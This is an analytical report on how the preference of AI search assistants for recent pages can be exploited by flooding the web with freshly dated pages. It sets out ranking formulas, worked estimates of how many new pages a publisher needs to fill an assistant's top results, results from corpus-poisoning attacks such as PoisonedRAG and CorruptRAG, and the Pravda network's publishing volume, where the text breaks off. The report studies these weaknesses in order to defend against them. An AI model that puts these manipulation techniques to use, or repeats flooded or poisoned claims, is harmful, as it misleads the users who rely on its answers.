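# How favouring new pages exposes AI search assistants to manipulation by mass publishing

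## How an assistant finds, dates and ranks the pages it answers from

A grounded assistant is an AI assistant that retrieves documents, usually web pages, and bases its answer on them. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity all work this way when they search the web. They use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system adds retrieved text to the language model's input before the model answers. Researchers at Facebook introduced RAG in 2020 (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*). Without retrieved text, a model has no information about events after its training, and it tends to give plausible but wrong answers about them.

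The documentation for Anthropic's *Web search tool* lists the cases in which Claude searches: recent events, current prices, and facts about companies or products that may have changed. Claude answers from memory on established facts, mathematics and basic science. The questions that lead to a web search are therefore disproportionately recency-sensitive, meaning that their best answer depends on recent information. A system that handles these questions has good reason to favour recent pages, but anyone can publish recent pages in large numbers.

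### From a question to a cited answer

Suppose a user asks which home internet provider is the most reliable. A page can gain from being new at five points before the assistant answers: when a crawler finds it, when the assistant adds a year to its search query, when the search engine scores the page, when a second model reorders the results, and when the language model reads the dates.

The assistant rarely searches for the user's exact words. OpenAI says ChatGPT search typically rewrites a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to search providers. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet to small ChatGPT and Gemini models 13 times through the companies' APIs. ChatGPT split each question into about four keyword-style queries and added the current year to 23% of them. Gemini wrote about three,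 closer to the original wording, and added a year to only 2%. A query containing "2026" will tend to match pages that print "2026", even if the user didn't ask about that year.

The rewritten queries also change from run to run. Between two ChatGPT runs on the same day, the queries overlapped by 2.7% and the cited pages by 15%. Publishers therefore cannot aim at one fixed search phrase, which seems to help someone with many differently worded pages more than someone with one.

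The consumer product behaves somewhat differently from the programming interface. In *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that the ChatGPT web app sends to the browser. GPT-5.5 in its fast "Instant" setting issued 1.45 queries per answer across 80 questions. GPT-5.4 in "Thinking" mode issued nearly 12 per answer across 30 questions, over about three rounds. Neither model ever searched for the user's exact words.

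Retrieval comes next, and it depends on a crawler, a program that downloads pages for a search index. A search of that index can't find a new page until the crawler has visited it. An operator whose crawler revisits a news site every few minutes and a small blog every few weeks favours the news site's new pages before any scoring begins.

RAG systems usually score passages by meaning. As Mu and colleagues describe it, an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. The retriever converts the query in the same way and takes the passages whose vectors are closest to it. A recency prior can affect the ranking at this point. This is any rule or learned tendency that scores a page higher because it is newer, before considering its content. In a simple version, each page gets a bonus that falls to half after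 a set time, its half-life. Grofsky (2025), in *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG*, used a default half-life of 14 days and warned that the bonus must act on a broad pool of candidates, because a first cut by similarity alone can throw out the newest relevant item.

It is hard to tell from outside how far commercial assistants apply such a bonus. Chen and Koudas found that ChatGPT's ranking followed similarity in meaning to the query more than shared words, but that neither explained much of it. The ranking is not borrowed from the familiar search engines either, since 97% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved were absent from Google's top 50 for the same queries. Any recency rule Google applies to its public results may therefore not carry over to ChatGPT.

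A reranker, a second model that is slower but more thorough than the initial search, then reorders the pages found. The reranker can be a language model, in which case dates in the text may affect its ranking. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which adding publication dates to passages affected the reranking. A system can therefore favour new pages even if its engineers never wrote a rule to do so.

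In Chen and Koudas's runs, ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average and cited three. It cited 43.8% of the pages at the top of its list and 3.5% of those at ranks 11 to 20. All 22,315 addresses it cited came from its own searches. Position itself also affected citation. When the researchers showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source in 60% of answers if that source came first and 43% if it came last. Gemini's model did not show this effect. A recency bonus, or anything else that moves a page up ChatGPT's list, therefore makes ChatGPT more likely to cite that page.

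Once ChatGPT has retrieved a page, the page's newness seems to have little effect on whether it is cited. Jiang and colleagues tested whether publication date could separate the pages that ChatGPT cited from those it retrieved but left out. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, recency scored 0.482 for GPT-5.3 and 0.535 for GPT-5.5, and neither score was distinguishable from 0.5. However, the test included only pages that had already been retrieved, so it could not detect a strong preference for new pages during retrieval.

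Last, the language model reads the selected text and writes the answer with its citations. It may not handle dates well. Oh and colleagues gave models two versions of the same Wikipedia page, for example one naming a hockey player's old team and the other his new one. Each version carried its revision time and a "collection date", which records when somebody downloaded the page and doesn't indicate the age of its content. When the researchers swapped only the collection dates, correct answers fell by 37.6 to 51.4 percentage points in five models with downloadable weights. Telling the models to ignore collection dates did not fix the problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 lost less than 2.5 points on a smaller set of pages. The large losses appeared only when the collection dates matched or were close to the date in the question.

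An irrelevant date can mislead a model, but a model may also overlook a date that matters. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) showed models 50 official recommendations that later lapsed, keeping the text the same and varying only the date on which the model was to answer. Changing the date alone shifted the answers modestly. When the researchers stated when the recommendation had stopped applying, the larger models switched their answers almost every time.

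### What a page's date is

All of this presupposes that a page has a date. In fact it has several, and the publisher writes most of them.

| Kind of date | Who sets it | Publisher's control |
|---|---|---|
| Stated publication date, printed on the page or in its markup | Publisher | Full |
| Last-modified date, in the markup or in the web server's reply | Publisher | Full; it can change when the content has not |
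| Date first crawled | Search operator | Indirect; a page at a new address starts afresh |
| Dates in the text | Publisher | Full; they often refer to events and not to the page |

The date Google shows beside a result is its own estimate of when the page was published or last changed significantly. Google combines several signals to make this estimate "because all factors can be prone to issues". Publishers supply two of them: a visible label such as "Posted" or "Last updated", and the machine-readable fields *datePublished* and *dateModified*. Google asks publishers to keep the two consistent, avoid future dates, and consider removing other dates from the page if its systems pick the wrong one. Publishers can ignore these requests, so protection against false dates depends on Google's estimate, and Google does not disclose how it weighs the signals.

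An assistant may get little information about a page's date. Anthropic's search tool attaches a single date field to each result, *page_age*, which the company defines as when "the site was last updated". According to TanStack's *Perplexity Search*, a third-party guide for developers, Perplexity's search returns both a date and a last-updated date, and developers can restrict results to the past hour, day, week, month or year. This restriction is a blunt way to favour new pages, because it excludes older pages entirely, however good they are, and it depends on the dates being correct.

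A page's date can also fail to reach the model. Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, planted codes in test pages and asked AI services to repeat them. Services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI never repeated a code placed in JSON-LD, the block of markup in which many publishers state their *datePublished*. A date that appears only there probably never reaches the model when it opens the page, although a search index may have read it earlier.

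The same researchers found that the services reuse saved copies of pages. After a test page changed, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated answers for a day or more. This delays corrections to existing pages, but a page at a new address has no old copy to replace, so it gets a small, unintended advantage.

OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* advises users to open a cited source and review when it was published or updated. This check is limited because the publisher chooses the date shown on the page.

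### Who is trying to sway the answer

The adversary can only publish on the open web and question the assistant like any other user. They can open ordinary accounts, set up websites, post as many pages as time and money allow, and give those pages any date. They have no access to the search index, the ranking code, the model or its training data.

*From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) considers a slightly narrower version of this adversary, limited to public platforms, and distinguishes two levels of effort. A minimal publisher registers accounts by hand and posts in the normal way. An operational publisher buys tools that build up an account's history, coordinate posting and generate fake engagement. The operational publisher has more resources but no more access to the assistant.

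Much of this activity is ordinary business. Generative engine optimization (GEO) means writing and placing content so that AI assistants cite or repeat it. A firm that rewrites its product page to answer a common question is doing GEO. Liu and colleagues invented a research topic and paid a vendor $14 to spread it across five public platforms, which was also GEO. A ranking system works only from the pages, which don't show why they were published.

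Mass publishing differs from three better-known attacks. Training-data poisoning changes what a model learns, so it can affect answers even when the assistant does not search. Indirect prompt injection hides commands in a page for the model to follow, whereas a mass publisher offers ordinary claims for the model to use as evidence. In corpus poisoning, the attacker writes directly into the collection of documents a system searches, such as a company's private store.

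Most academic studies of attacks focus on corpus poisoning. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted 64 studies that mainly present attacks, and 42 of them start by planting content before retrieval. According to Mu and colleagues, such an attack succeeds only if the planted text resembles the question closely enough for the system to retrieve it and then overrides what the model would otherwise have answered. A web publisher has to meet both conditions too. But while an attacker with write access can put text straight into the collection, the publisher must first get pages crawled and indexed, then compete with everything else on the web. Success rates from laboratory poisoning studies therefore do not carry over directly to live assistants.

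### Four views of the weakness

What can this adversary achieve, and by what means? The answers fall into four camps.

One view is that assistants are right to favour new pages, because old pages can cause wrong answers even when nobody is trying to manipulate the assistant. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, a single outdated document turned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's into wrong ones, though neither model was told to trust it. On this view, manipulation is a problem to manage, but no reason to stop favouring recent material.

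Others see the preference for new pages as an opening for flooding, which means publishing many pages with the same message so that they fill the results for a question. If every new page gets a ranking bonus, so does each page in the flood. When most of a model's sources then make the same claim, the model has little basis for rejecting it.

A third camp disagrees with both sides and argues that manipulation succeeds where little reliable material exists (a data void). In their view, almost any page can influence an assistant's answer there, whatever its date and however few similar pages exist.

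The remaining view is that where a page is published matters more than how many pages there are or how new they are. The main evidence for it comes from Liu and colleagues, who found that one article on a site that assistants already often cite had more impact than over 20 matched posts elsewhere.

These views can all be partly true, and real campaigns make them hard to separate, since a campaign may well put many new pages about a neglected question on well-chosen sites all at once. But they predict different things. If newness earns citations, the same page with an older date should lose some. If the number of pages matters, the twentieth page should add something that the first did not. If the weakness comes from missing coverage, it should shrink as soon as one good page on the subject appears. If it comes from placement, it should depend on the host site, so moving a single page should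 matter more than adding nineteen. The choice of defence depends on which of these views is right. For example, making new sites wait for full ranking weight does nothing about a post on an old and popular platform.

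## The case for ranking new pages higher

Search engines favoured new pages long before AI assistants existed, because a page's age often affects whether it answers the question. A report on the Wimbledon final of three years ago matches the question "Who won Wimbledon?" in every respect except the date. Google's *Giving you fresher, more recent search results* (2011) gives a similar example. Somebody who types "olympics" probably wants the next Games, not those of 1900, so Google's freshness algorithm looks for recent pages even if the user gives no year.

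Temporal information retrieval is the branch of search research that deals with such cases. Its researchers have studied for more than 20 years how much a page's age should count and for which questions. Their results are the best argument for recency priors, but they also show how easily a system can give recency too much weight.

### A prior that falls with age

In 2003, Li and Croft's *Time-Based Language Models* expressed the preference for new documents mathematically. They used queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which human assessors judge which documents in a fixed collection are relevant to each query. For each query, they could plot when the relevant documents had appeared. Often these were spread fairly evenly over the years, but for some queries they clustered in a particular past period, and for others near the collection's most recent dates. Li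 and Croft went through 100 queries by hand and picked out 36 of this last, recency-sensitive kind. The collection itself contained more recent documents than old ones, but the relevant documents for these queries were skewed much further towards recent dates.

Their starting point was a standard ranking method called query likelihood. For each document D, the system estimates how probable it is that text like D's would produce the words of the query. It then multiplies this likelihood by a prior, the probability that D is relevant before the system has looked at the query:

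P(D | query) ∝ P(query | D) × P(D)

Most earlier systems gave every document the same prior, which has no effect on the order and so drops out. That amounts to assuming that age never matters. Li and Croft used an exponential prior instead:

P(D) = λ × e^(−λ × (T_C − T_D))

T_D is the month the document was created and T_C is the month of the newest document in the collection, so T_C − T_D is the document's age in months. The constant e is about 2.718, and λ sets how fast the prior falls with age. The λ at the front is the same for every document, so it doesn't change their order.

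The half-life of this prior is about 0.69 divided by λ. On 20 training queries, the best value of λ was 0.01, which gives a half-life of 69 months. At that value, a document scored half as much as an equally good match that was nearly six years newer.

Li and Croft also added the prior to a second method, the relevance model, which finds documents that match the query, adds other words from them to the query, and searches again. With the prior, newer documents contribute more to the expanded query. The best λ for this method was 0.02, a half-life of just under three years.

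They compared the prior with two shortcuts that were common at the time. The first sorted the top 100 or 500 results by date. The second averaged each result's topic rank and date rank, with a small weight on the date. The table gives average precision on the 16 remaining queries. This score runs from 0 to 1 and rises as relevant documents move up the list.

| Use of dates | Query likelihood | Relevance model |
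|---|---|---|
| None | 0.158 | 0.156 |
| Top 100 sorted by date | 0.155 | 0.145 |
| Top 500 sorted by date | 0.118 | 0.094 |
| Weighted average of ranks | 0.159 | 0.161 |
| Exponential prior | 0.164 | 0.158 |

The prior improved query likelihood by about 4% and beat both shortcuts. It barely helped the relevance model. The weighted average did better there, although the prior had scored higher on the training queries (0.219 against 0.204). With only 16 test queries, differences this small could easily be due to chance. Sorting the top 500 documents by date did much more damage, cutting average precision by a quarter with one method and by about 40% with the other, even though Li and Croft had chosen these queries because their answers were recent. Their data favour a mild preference for new documents over a strong one.

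The choice of queries also helped the prior. Li and Croft selected them after seeing when the relevant documents had appeared, information no search engine has when a query arrives. They left recognising such queries automatically to future work.

### Recognising when a question needs new pages

Researchers at Yahoo built a web search system that uses a classifier to detect recency-sensitive queries and a separate model to rank results for them. They presented it in *Towards Recency Ranking in Web Search* (2010). A patent application by Dong, Chang and colleagues, *Incorporating Recency in Network Search Using Machine Learning* (2011), describes the system in detail.

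The classifier looks for wording that has suddenly become more common. It compares the current period, for example the hour from 10 to 11 on a Wednesday morning, with the hour before and with the same hour a day, a week and a month earlier. For each period it builds simple statistical models of language from the queries people typed, from the pages that appeared, and from the queries whose results included news. With each kind of model it then calculates a "buzz" score:

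buzz = the largest value of [log P(query | current period) − log P(query | earlier period)]

A high score means the query has become much more likely than in at least one earlier period. If a weighted sum of the scores passes a threshold, the classifier marks the query as recency-sensitive. To set the weights and the threshold, the researchers suggested asking people to judge about 2,000 queries on the day users typed them. The judges had to watch for surges in searches by people who didn't want news. When an actor dies, for example, searches for the actor's old films go up, but new pages don't serve those searches any better.

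Recency priors could bury good old pages about history or mathematics. The classifier prevents this by leaving queries that aren't recency-sensitive to the ordinary ranking model, which doesn't consider freshness. A later system, in *Recency Ranking by Diversification of Result Set* (2024), mixes fresh and older results according to how likely the user is to want recent content, instead of making a yes-or-no decision.

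The second part, the ranking model, needed examples of good rankings to learn from. Human editors graded how well each page served a query on a five-step scale: perfect, excellent, good, fair and bad. They first ignored time, then lowered the grade if the page was out of date. Part of the resulting scheme looks like this:

| Grade ignoring time | If somewhat outdated | If very outdated |
|---|---|---|
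| Perfect | Excellent | Good |
| Excellent | Good | Fair |
| Good | Fair | Bad |

Editors could also raise a grade by one or two steps for especially current pages. Dong and colleagues illustrated these adjustments with an ongoing aeroplane hijacking. Editors would lower the grade of a week-old report by one or two steps, however closely it matched the query. They would raise the grade of a report on the negotiations from the past few hours, even if the page also carried unrelated stories.

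The editors judged whether the content was out of date, which was related to its age but not the same thing. Of 1,888 time-sensitive pages with known dates, 1,259 kept their grade, 534 lost one step and 95 lost two. Most pages that kept their grade were less than 10 days old, and most that lost one step were less than 60 days old. Pages for web searches about current events therefore went out of date within weeks, whereas the best half-lives in Li and Croft's archive were years long.

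The ranking model learned to predict the adjusted grades from clues to a page's age: dates in its text, when the crawler first found a link to it, and sudden increases in links or clicks. If a page had no date, the system could record its age as ten million days so that the page would not be treated as new.

The fixed steps in the table were a weakness. In *Joint Relevance and Freshness Learning From Clickthroughs for News Search*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2012) asked editors to grade results from one day of Yahoo news searches and compared the lowered grades with how often users clicked each result. The correlation averaged 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement, and varied greatly between queries. Articles about the Casey Anthony murder trial lost their clicks quickly as new stories came out, while articles about a season of *The Bachelorette* kept theirs much longer, so no single rule for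 lowering grades fits both.

Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the rule with a weight that their model learned from clicks:

score = a × freshness + (1 − a) × relevance

The weight *a* lies between 0 and 1 and differs for each query, depending on signs such as a sudden rise in searches. The model with this weight outperformed several standard ranking methods without one. In *Learning to Rank for Freshness and Relevance*, Dai, Shokouhi and Davison also argued for training on freshness and relevance together, because improving one can harm the other.

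### From the newest period to the right one

Some questions depend on time but call for old pages. A person who looks up a bombing from ten years ago will probably want reports from the days and weeks after it, and a recency prior would rank those below any passing mention from last month. Li and Croft gave the example of "star wars". In a news archive, many of the relevant documents date from the Reagan years, when the phrase was a nickname for a missile defence programme. Wang and colleagues made the same point about the query "bin laden death". They thought older reports with better coverage and more authority were preferable to the latest ones.

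An exponential prior is highest at the newest date. One solution is to use a bell-shaped curve centred on the date of an event, which favours pages from around that time. Grofsky credits Metzler and colleagues with taking this approach in 2009. If the question names a date, as in "What was true as of July 2022?", Grofsky's own system first removes every document from after that date.

An assistant should generally use pages from the period the question is about. For questions that lead it to search the web, that period is usually the present, which strengthens the case for ranking new pages higher.

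### The same idea in grounded assistants

A RAG system that ranks passages only by similarity in meaning has the problem Li and Croft set out to fix. Gade and Jetcheva (2024) showed this with tennis results in *It's About Time*. They turned a table of Grand Slam matches from 1978 to 2019 into 50,000 short passages, each with the date of the match. They then asked questions such as "Who won the US Open women's singles final?", assigning each question a date on which it was supposedly asked.

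Their baseline was Atlas, a RAG system that compares only meaning. Their own version, TempRALM, adds a time score:

time score = c / (date of question − date of passage)

The constant c controls the weight given to time. The researchers rescaled the time scores to have the same average and spread as the similarity scores, then added the two. They also excluded any passage dated later than the question.

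The test used 128 questions about matches in 2019. One version gave the questions dates in 2019, and the other gave them dates in 2020, before the next tournament had changed the answer. With 2019 dates, Atlas answered 77% correctly and TempRALM 78%. With 2020 dates, Atlas fell to 42% and TempRALM to 73%. Atlas had relied mainly on "2019" appearing in both the question and the passage to find the right match, so its accuracy fell when the year in the question changed.

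Something similar could happen to an assistant that adds the current year to its search queries, as ChatGPT sometimes does. In early January, the most recent good page on many subjects will be dated the previous year. A score that measures the time between two dates doesn't have this problem.

Grofsky's fused score uses a half-life instead:

score = a × similarity + (1 − a) × 0.5^(age / half-life)

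The published defaults are a = 0.7 and a half-life of 14 days, so a page from today gets a bonus of 0.3, a two-week-old page gets 0.15 and a four-week-old page gets 0.075. Redis, a database company, describes the same 70–30 split in its documentation for ranking an AI assistant's stored memories and calls it the most common configuration.

These formulas treat age very differently. The next table shows how much of a one-day-old page's recency score remains as the page gets older. The figures follow from the formulas, using λ = 0.02 for Li and Croft and omitting TempRALM's rescaling.

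| Age of page | Li and Croft | TempRALM | Grofsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 weeks | 99% | 7% | 53% |
| 1 month | 98% | 3% | 24% |
| 1 year | 79% | 0.3% | Almost 0 |

The scores also enter the ranking differently, since Li and Croft multiply by theirs and the other two add theirs. Even so, the newer formulas give a page nearly all of its advantage in its first days or weeks.

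With Grofsky's defaults, that advantage is large. An old page whose bonus has run out needs a similarity score 0.43 higher (0.3 divided by 0.7) to outrank a page published today. In Grofsky's main test, on 4,500 descriptions of software vulnerabilities, the similarity scores of relevant items on one topic had a standard deviation of 0.06 to 0.10. The old page would need a lead of more than four standard deviations, so at these settings the recency bonus largely decides the order of pages that are all on topic.

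Grofsky tested whether this finds the newest relevant item by running five queries on the vulnerability data, each asking for the latest flaw of a certain type. Ranking by similarity alone never put the newest relevant item in the top ten. The default settings did so for two queries, and giving recency more weight (a = 0.3) did so for three. However, the share of top-ten results that were on topic fell from 84% with similarity alone to 76% with the defaults and 68% with a = 0.3. For privilege escalation flaws, the newest item's wording matched the query so poorly that even the heavier recency weight only moved it from rank 2,173 to rank 104.

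On a second collection, of about 850,000 computer logon records, the default settings failed on both queries. Both queries succeeded only after Grofsky changed a to 0.3 and shortened the half-life to three days. Two queries are too few to establish the best settings, but they show that settings chosen for one collection may fail on another. Grofsky recommends shorter half-lives for breaking news and longer ones for technical documentation, and describes the benefit of the prior as real but partial.

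### What outdated pages cost

The most direct argument for recency weighting is what happens when an assistant reads an outdated page. Ahmed and colleagues compiled 317 "knowledge reversals", cases in which official advice or rules had changed: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in the policies of online platforms. One legal example is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies. Each case has a question, the current and old answers, and a document supporting each answer.

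The researchers first asked a model the question with no document. If it gave the current answer, they asked again with the outdated document in its input, and counted the model as "poisoned" if its answer was no longer correct. This excluded questions the model would have got wrong anyway. The documents were genuine and reported advice that had once been correct.

The rates of 30% and 37% mentioned earlier, for small Llama and Qwen models, come from the mildest version of this test, which used the medical questions and a neutral heading that gave only the document's year. When the researchers told the models to follow the document if it conflicted with what they had learned in training, the rates rose to 66% and 75%.

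Both models date from 2024, but knowing more does not solve the problem by itself. GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of the questions in each field correctly on its own, yet it changed 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after seeing one outdated document. It changed a much smaller share in the other fields, such as 2 of 18 in software, though those samples were small.

Current documents had the opposite effect. When the researchers gave six models the up-to-date medical document and told them to follow it, the models corrected 97 to 100% of the questions they had previously got wrong, and no correct answer became wrong. The models were following whichever document they received, so the choice of document is very important. They can't be relied on to use dates to check that choice. In the test that changed only the date of the question, the two largest models switched to the current answer in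 just 6 and 7 of 50 cases.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore tried to remove outdated documents before the model saw them. Their collection held one current and two outdated documents for each question, and their reranker scored each document as follows:

score = 0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions a replaced recommendation

Recency here runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. With accurate dates, the reranker reduced poisoning in all four combinations of model and field that they tested:

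| Field and model | Similarity only | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen | 64.0% | 54.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% | 61.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen | 60.9% | 56.3% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% | 52.9% |

The reductions range from 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four are statistically significant. In an earlier, idealised test, a simpler recency rule with correct dates eliminated poisoning, which had affected 16 of 66 answers for GPT-4o and 27 of 77 for a Claude model. The researchers do not regard that result as a realistic estimate. In the fuller test, more than half of the answers were still poisoned with the reranker on. Recency weighting is therefore worth having, but it protects only weakly against outdated pages, even under good conditions.

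### Honest dates and no one trying to be ranked

These methods rely on correct dates, but on the open web publishers write most of the dates themselves. When Ahmed and colleagues removed the dates, the reranker lost most of its benefit. Three of the four poisoning rates improved by 1 to 4 points, and the fourth got slightly worse. When they supplied incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document in any field, and it did worse than ranking by similarity alone.

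The methods also assume that people publish pages to inform readers, not to influence a ranking. That was true of most of the test material. Li and Croft used a fixed archive of newspaper articles and government documents; Gade and Jetcheva used a table of tennis results; Grofsky used a government database and system logs; and Ahmed and colleagues used official recommendations. None of these collections contained a page written to win a place in the results, so none of the experiments measured what a recency prior would do for such a page.

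Dong and colleagues worked with the open web and took some precautions. They treated links from other sites as more reliable evidence of a page's age than links within the same site, and filtered spam when looking for suddenly popular pages. But their classifier also used the wording of newly published pages to decide whether a query was recency-sensitive, so a burst of new pages about some phrase could in principle help switch on the ranking model that favours new pages.

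Accurate dates would not solve this second problem. If somebody publishes a page this morning only to change an assistant's answer, the page really is new, and a recency prior will give it the same bonus as a genuine news report.

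## The case that a flood of new pages sways answers

Whether a flood of new pages sways answers depends first on the size of the bonus for newness. A small bonus still leaves a weak page from this morning below a good page from last year, but a large enough one puts it above. A publisher can then win a place with a page that is recent but not good, and ten places by publishing ten such pages.

Grofsky's fused score is convenient here because its settings are public. The calculations below come from a model rather than measurements of any product, and commercial assistants have further steps that the formula leaves out.

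### What the bonus buys

At the default settings, a page's score is 0.7 times its similarity to the question, plus a bonus that starts at 0.30 and has all but vanished after a year. Suppose a year-old page is an excellent match for a question, with a similarity of 0.90, and a page from this morning is a mediocre match at 0.60:

Old page: 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.00 = 0.63

New page: 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.30 = 0.72

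The new page wins, and no old page could beat it, because even an old page with a perfect similarity of 1 would score only 0.70. A new page with a similarity as low as 0.48 could still outrank the old page at 0.90, because the bonus makes up for a similarity gap of 0.43.

Suppose the system passes ten pages to the language model, and somebody has published ten pages this morning that each match the question at 0.60. The new pages take all ten places, and the old page comes eleventh, so it never reaches the model. The publisher didn't have to refute the old page or write anything as good.

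This advantage fades as the new pages get older:

| Age of the newer page | Bonus | Similarity gap it can overcome | Similarity needed to match the 0.90 page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published today | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 1 week | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 weeks | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| 4 weeks | 0.075 | 0.11 | 0.79 |
| 8 weeks | 0.019 | 0.03 | 0.87 |

A page at 0.60 stays ahead of the old page for about a week. A publisher would need to add about 1.4 new pages a day (10 divided by 7) to keep ten such pages under a week old, which one person could manage for a single question.

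Closer matches need replacing less often. Pages at 0.75 stay ahead for three weeks, so one new page every two days is enough. If the half-life were three days, pages at 0.60 would fall behind after a day and a half, and the publisher would need six or seven new ones a day. A publisher could keep that up with a language model and a publishing script, though not by hand. A shorter half-life would also take the bonus away from honest pages sooner.

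These rates hold only if the system has the true age of each page. If it relies on the publisher's stated date, the publisher can keep the same ten pages "new" indefinitely.

The model has two limits. First, every new page gets the bonus, including honest ones, so only similarity affects the order of pages published on the same day. On the morning after an election, a flood would have to compete with hundreds of genuine reports that get the same 0.30 bonus. The formula therefore leaves a question most exposed when all the good pages about it are old. Second, many such questions aren't recency-sensitive, so a system that checks for this first, as Yahoo's did, would not apply the bonus to them.

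Second, the bonus for newness helps a page only if the page is similar enough to the query to pass the first cut. In Grofsky's vulnerability data, the newest relevant item was among the 50 most similar items for only one query in five, so a cut at 50 would have excluded it for the other queries. When Grofsky scored the whole collection instead, the bonus alone moved the newest item on cross-site scripting, a common type of website flaw, from 90th place to 5th at the default settings, ahead of dozens of closer matches. The item was a real description that nobody had written to rank well.

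### What each extra page adds

A publisher has a reason to publish hundreds of pages even if ten can fill all ten places. The assistant's rewritten queries change from run to run, so the publisher can't know exactly what it will search for. Each differently worded page is another chance of matching the query closely.

Suppose that each page's similarity to a query is a random draw from a bell curve with an average of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.08. That spread is in the middle of the range Grofsky found among relevant items on one topic. The expected similarity of the best page, and of the tenth best, then depends on how many pages there are:

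| Pages published | Best match | Tenth-best match |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | – |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.79 |

The first nine extra pages raise the best match by 0.12, the next 90 by 0.08, and the next 900 by 0.06. The gains shrink because a new page raises the best match only if it beats all the earlier ones, and the chance that the hundredth page is the best so far is one in a hundred. The tenth-best match improves more, which matters to anyone who wants to fill all ten places. Actual gains would be smaller than those in the table, since pages that a language model rewrites from one original tend to resemble each other and so aren't independent draws.

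Publishing a thousand pages instead of one raises the best match score by 0.26, while publishing a page today instead of a year ago raises its score by 0.43. At these settings, being new does more than publishing in bulk to lift a single page above older ones, and the extra pages mainly fill the remaining places in the results.

### When the retrieved pages agree

Filling the results would achieve little if language models treated ten copies of a claim as one piece of evidence. In *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge* (2024), Jin and colleagues gave retrieval-augmented models mixtures of truthful, misleading and irrelevant passages, and found that the models tended to adopt the claim that appeared most often. The models also favoured evidence that agreed with what they had learned in training, so repetition should have the most influence on subjects that their training barely covered. These models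 are now at least two years old, and newer ones may handle repeated claims differently.

The best-known attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues first described in 2024. For each question, they chose a false answer and planted five passages supporting it in a collection of millions of texts. The system gave the false answer about 90% of the time. It retrieved five passages per question, so the planted ones could fill its whole input, as the ten new pages do in the model above. The attack worked without a recency bonus because the planted passages repeated the question and so matched it very closely.

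That result is now mostly of historical interest, because the systems under attack had no reranker. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, repeated several of these attacks with one added. They trained two small rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, on ordinary text that contained no attacks. They also attached the user's question to every candidate passage before reranking, so that a planted passage gained nothing by repeating it. The table shows how often each attack produced the false answer on a set of 500 questions:

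| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, without access to the system's models | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG, second version | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

Yang and colleagues think a reranker can recognise a passage whose parts don't fit together because, unlike a retriever, it reads the question and the passage together. Adding a reranker weakened the attacks that had done best against plain retrieval the most, and the disinformation attack, which had started out weakest, the least. The disinformation attack then did about as well as PoisonedRAG and the second version of CorruptRAG, and far better than CorruptRAG's first version. This matters for the open web because a mass publisher's pages may well be coherent articles that happen to be false.

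Other results from the same work suggest that an attacker may need only one page, if that page reaches the model. CorruptRAG plants only one passage per question, yet it succeeded about 85% of the time when there was no reranker. Yang and colleagues then designed an attack to get past rerankers, and it also remained effective with a single planted document.

These experiments probably overstate the danger in one respect, because the attackers wrote directly into the collection and the model that produced the answers in the table, Llama 3 8B, was small and weak. Even without an attack, it got only 33 to 41% of the questions right. The experiments probably also understate the danger, because Yang and colleagues did not test a recency bonus combined with a reranker. A reranker can only reorder the pages it receives, so if the bonus has already filled the pool with one publisher's pages, even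 a very good reranker can only choose the best of them.

### The Pravda network

People who argue that a flood of new pages sways answers most often cite the Pravda network, a group of websites that copy pro-Kremlin material and translate it automatically. It is separate from the older Russian site Pravda.ru. Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea.

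The usual figure for the network's size comes from the American Sunlight Project's *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025). The US nonprofit identified 97 distinct sites, which target countries, languages, organisations such as NATO, and individual leaders. The sites only repost articles from Russian outlets such as RT and TASS and messages from Telegram channels.

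To estimate the network's output, the researchers picked ten sites at random and counted the articles each published in 48 hours. The counts ranged from 3 on the site for Guinea-Bissau to 1,112 on the Serbian-language site, with an average of 213.4. Scaling that average up to the whole network gave 20,273 articles every 48 hours, or more than 3.6 million a year.

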